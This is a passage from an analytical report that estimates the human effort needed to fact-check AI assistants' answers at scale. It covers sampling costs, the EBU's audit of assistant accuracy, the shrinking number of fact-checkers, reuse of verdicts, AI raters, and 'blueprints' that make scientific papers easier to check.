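The largest services give far more than a million answers a day. Adam Fry of OpenAI said in an interview that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion users and handled about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, puts Google at 13.7 billion searches a day, which would mean about 2.7 billion search-like queries a day for ChatGPT. However, OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

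Older data give a lower figure. In mid-2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Tech Digest reported that a paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard found that people were looking for information in 24% of conversations that July. If the same share applies to messages, people sent about 600 million such messages a day. Scaling that up with the growth in users gives roughly one billion a day now.

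Even the lower figure is a thousand times the volume in the worked case. OpenAI counted about seven claims per answer in ordinary ChatGPT use, so one billion answers would contain about seven billion claims. At 2.4 minutes each, checking them all once would take 35 million full-time checkers.

### Measuring errors by topic, language and version

Measuring the average error rate takes little work by comparison. Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point requires checking 1,825 claims. At 8.8 minutes per claim, that takes 268 hours, or between three and four days for a team of ten. At the specialists' 25 minutes per claim, the same team needs about two weeks.

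One average can hide large differences, though. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so an English-only audit is weak evidence about the answers most users get. The table below shows how the checking work grows for a developer that releases four versions a year and wants the same precision for every figure, assuming 8.8 minutes per claim and 1,800 working hours a year.

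| Error rates wanted for each version | Claims a year | Full-time checkers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rate | 7,300 | Fewer than 1 |
| One for each of ten topics and one for each of ten languages | 73,000 | 6 |
| One for every combination of topic and language | 730,000 | 59 |
| One for every combination of topic, language and four claim types | 2,920,000 | 238 |

Separate figures for each topic and each language are fairly cheap because every claim counts towards both. A sample of 18,250 claims spread evenly over the combinations contains 1,825 for each topic and 1,825 for each language. The cost multiplies only when someone wants a figure for a specific combination, such as how often the model gets causal claims about medicine wrong in Portuguese.

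If only 1% of claims are false and the developer wants to estimate each rate to within a fifth of its value, the number of checkers in the last row rises to more than 1,200. That is still about 1% of the number needed to check every claim in the worked case, and it doesn't grow with the number of users.

### The broadcasters' audit as a test

In one large human audit, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists reviewed 3,062 answers from AI assistants, about 11 each. Most of the answers were to the same 30 questions, which the organisers chose from real audience searches and put to four assistants in 14 languages. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context.

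At seven claims per answer and 8.8 minutes per claim, reviewing the 3,062 answers would take about 3,100 hours, or 11 to 12 hours per journalist. The service in the worked case would write that many answers in less than four and a half minutes. The estimate of review time seems plausible for people who also had news to report, although rating a whole answer may take less time than judging every claim in it. It excludes translating the questions, briefing the journalists and rechecking the problems they reported. The EBU describes the work as intensive and time-consuming at every stage.

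The audit was large enough to show big differences between assistants. The journalists found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Poor sourcing accounted for most of the difference between Gemini and the others. With about 675 answers per assistant, that difference is far too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the one-point gap between Copilot and ChatGPT.

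The results are much less precise for a single broadcaster. Each set of reviews covered about 118 answers, so a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about nine points. For one assistant at one broadcaster, with about 30 answers, the margin is about 18 points.

The small number of questions also makes the overall rate uncertain. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because results vary this much between questions, a different set of 30 could have moved the overall rate by roughly four points in either direction. Having more journalists review more answers to the same questions wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

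The audit was also slow relative to AI development. The assistants wrote the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and the EBU published the results on 21 October. By then ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A few months can make a difference: between an earlier round that the BBC ran alone and this one, the share of BBC answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 45% figure the following summer.

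### How many checkers there are

Professional fact-checkers are far too few for the larger totals. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked fact-checking projects since 2014, counted 437 active ones on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Supplying 100,000 checkers would take about 230 people per project, working only on AI answers. Even the 15,000 needed for uncertain claims would take 34 per project.

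The number of fact-checking projects is falling. More than 30 closed in 2025 and only ten opened. In an International Fact-Checking Network survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations, three-quarters said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the past year. Some of the funding had come from Meta, which ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025. About a third of the world's projects were in Meta's programme at the time.

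Fact-checkers also publish relatively little. In the first five months of 2025, they tagged about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a system that helps search engines find fact-checks. That is about 250 a day, while the service in the worked case makes 20 million claims a day. Not every fact-checker uses the tags, and a published article takes much more work than a verdict in an audit, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

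Recruiting ordinary online raters would be easier. At $15 an hour, 100,000 of them would cost $12 million a day, or $12 per answer. Few services could charge that much for a routine question. These raters also matched the reference labels only about three-quarters of the time.

Specialists are the hardest checkers to find, and DeepFact found that even experts from a neighbouring field were often too far from the subject. At 25 minutes per claim, one specialist can check 19 claims a day, or about one answer. If a narrow field had 200 active researchers and each spent an hour a week checking AI claims, together they could check 480 claims a week, not much more than one deep research report contains.

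Peer review, which relies on the same people, already shows signs of strain. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

### Checking only the claims that matter

Most claims in an answer could be wrong without doing much harm. In the paragraphs that Wanner and colleagues examined, only 4.3 of 22.4 claims on average were vital to the question. Checking only the vital claims would reduce the number of checkers needed from 100,000 to about 19,000. If only one answer in 20 dealt with something serious, such as health, law or money, and checkers skipped the rest, fewer than 1,000 would be enough.

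But the remaining claims are likely to be the difficult ones. If they take a specialist 25 minutes each, the service needs about 10,000 specialists. Someone also has to decide which claims are vital, and often can't tell from the question. A person who asks when a patent expires may just be curious, or may be about to start manufacturing.

This approach makes human checking realistic where serious claims are easy to recognise, such as drug doses given by an AI medical assistant. For a general chatbot, an AI system would have to pick out the serious claims, and people would need to check a sample of the rest.

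### Reusing verdicts

Many people ask the same questions, so a verdict on one answer can often be reused for others. At 2.4 minutes per claim, the service would need 10,000 checkers if 90% of the 20 million daily claims matched an earlier verdict, and 1,000 if 99% did. Reuse can also make better checks practical. When 10,000 answers share one verdict, a specialist's 25-minute check works out to 0.15 seconds per answer.

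By June 2024 the Duke Reporters' Lab had made data on more than 240,000 fact-checked claims available to researchers. That is just over 1% of one day's claims in the worked case. The data mostly covers statements by politicians and posts on social media, so it would match few of the claims in ordinary AI answers, and a developer would have to build most of its own collection of fact-checked claims.

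Old verdicts are least useful for fast-changing news, where AI assistants also make many mistakes. In the broadcasters' audit, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing. A verdict on that figure could be out of date within hours. The number of World Cup host countries hardly ever changes, so a verdict on it could be reused for longer, but the assistants seldom got it wrong.

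Matching can also introduce errors. Software can treat two sentences about France's population as identical even though only one includes the overseas departments. If the original verdict is wrong, reusing it repeats the mistake in every answer that matches it. A shared collection of verdicts therefore needs expiry dates, strict matching and a second full check of the verdicts used most.

### When errors become rare

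Lower error rates reduce harm without more checking. If 5% of the 20 million claims are false, readers receive a million false claims a day, and at 1% they receive 200,000. But growth in use can offset part of this reduction. ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months, a rise of 20%. If each user asks as much as before, the error rate has to fall by a sixth in those two months to keep the number of false claims constant.

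Checking everything also becomes a worse bargain as errors get rarer. Suppose checkers take 2.4 minutes per claim and catch 75% of the false ones:

| Share of claims that are false | Checking time per error caught | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 minutes | $16 |
| 1% | 5 hours 20 minutes | $80 |
| 0.1% | 53 hours | $800 |

Catching a wrong drug dose may be worth $800, but catching a wrong publication date is not. The EBU notes that a single error about health, security or conflict can do serious damage even when errors are uncommon, and that readers may trust assistants more as the assistants improve. In a 2025 BBC survey, just over a third of British adults already said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Lower error rates are a good reason not to check everything, but claims that could do serious harm still need checking.

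### Letting AI check AI

AI raters are the only checkers that could cover every claim at this volume. At $1.16 per claim, the better GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval would cost $23 million a day in the worked case, almost twice as much as the online raters. Specialists would cost about ten times as much as DeepFact-Eval, at 25 minutes per claim and $30 an hour. SAFE would cost only about $190,000 a day, but it did badly on research claims. AI prices tend to fall quickly, so the human share of the work is likely to matter more in the long run.

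That share depends on how many claims the AI rater passes to people. If it passes on 1% instead of 15%, the service needs 1,000 checkers instead of 15,000, but the rater's confident mistakes still reach readers. Jain and colleagues' rater was wrong on nearly 8% of the sentences it decided alone. At that rate, the service would give about 1.3 million wrong verdicts a day on the 17 million claims that no person sees. A current rater should do better, and checking a random sample of a few thousand of those claims would show how much better.

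Ma gives two reasons not to rely on better AI alone. Companies that sell fake scientific papers can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. And AI verification of scientific papers is still weak, partly because long prose makes it hard to see how the claims depend on one another. The first reason applies mainly where anyone can submit material, as at a journal. It applies less to a developer checking its own chatbot, because the developer controls both the model and the rater.

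### Making scientific work easier to check

Ma states that a field's filters keep working only if the effort of verifying one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the people in the field can do. To stay within that limit, an institution can accept less material or make each item easier to check.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors barred text generated by language models from both new and existing articles, Bill Adair reported for the Duke Reporters' Lab. Editors may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, said that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause disruption on a much larger scale than any human editor.

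In May 2026, Ma proposed making papers easier to check by publishing each one with a "blueprint", a diagram that lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which of them support, expand or contradict one another. The idea comes from mathematics, where people who translate long proofs into computer-checkable form first break them into a network of small statements. Volunteers can then work on one statement without understanding the whole proof. In science, the blueprint is only meant to make inspection easier.

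For a drug trial, for example, the blueprint might link the claim that the drug reduces pain to the trial's results and to the assumption that patients who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. A statistician could examine that assumption without reconstructing the argument from the whole paper.

A blueprint saves work overall only if enough people check the paper. Suppose it takes the author ten hours and saves each checker an hour and a half. At least seven people would have to check the paper to save more time than the author spent, so three peer reviewers alone would not justify it. Blueprints are most worthwhile for papers that many people rely on, such as those behind medical guidelines.

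AI can write a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, so requiring blueprints would do little to restore the effort that used to discourage bad submissions. A blueprint would still help the checker, because a false link between a claim and its evidence is easier to find in a diagram than in thirty pages of prose. The proposal also deals only with whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims, so reviewers would still have to judge whether the work is new and whether it matters.

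AI developers could apply the same idea to ordinary answers by attaching the quotation, date and definition behind each claim. Even someone doing a full check would then start with some evidence instead of having to search for all of it.

### The assumption that moves the estimate most

For a service of a given size, the estimate depends most on the share of claims that people have to check. That share is 100% when people check everything and 15% when an AI rater sends them only the claims it is unsure about. It falls to about 1% when people check only the vital claims in one in 20 answers, and to less than 0.01% of a single day's claims when they only measure the average error rate.

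The other assumptions matter much less. Moving from online raters to specialists multiplies the time per claim by about ten, and using majority votes multiplies the work by 5.5. Counting seven claims per answer instead of 20 cuts the work by about two-thirds.

A company with 1,000 full-time checkers could therefore check 1% of the claims in the worked case at 2.4 minutes per claim, or 0.1% at 25 minutes. At the lower estimate of ChatGPT's volume, the same 1,000 people could check one claim in 35,000 at 2.4 minutes each.
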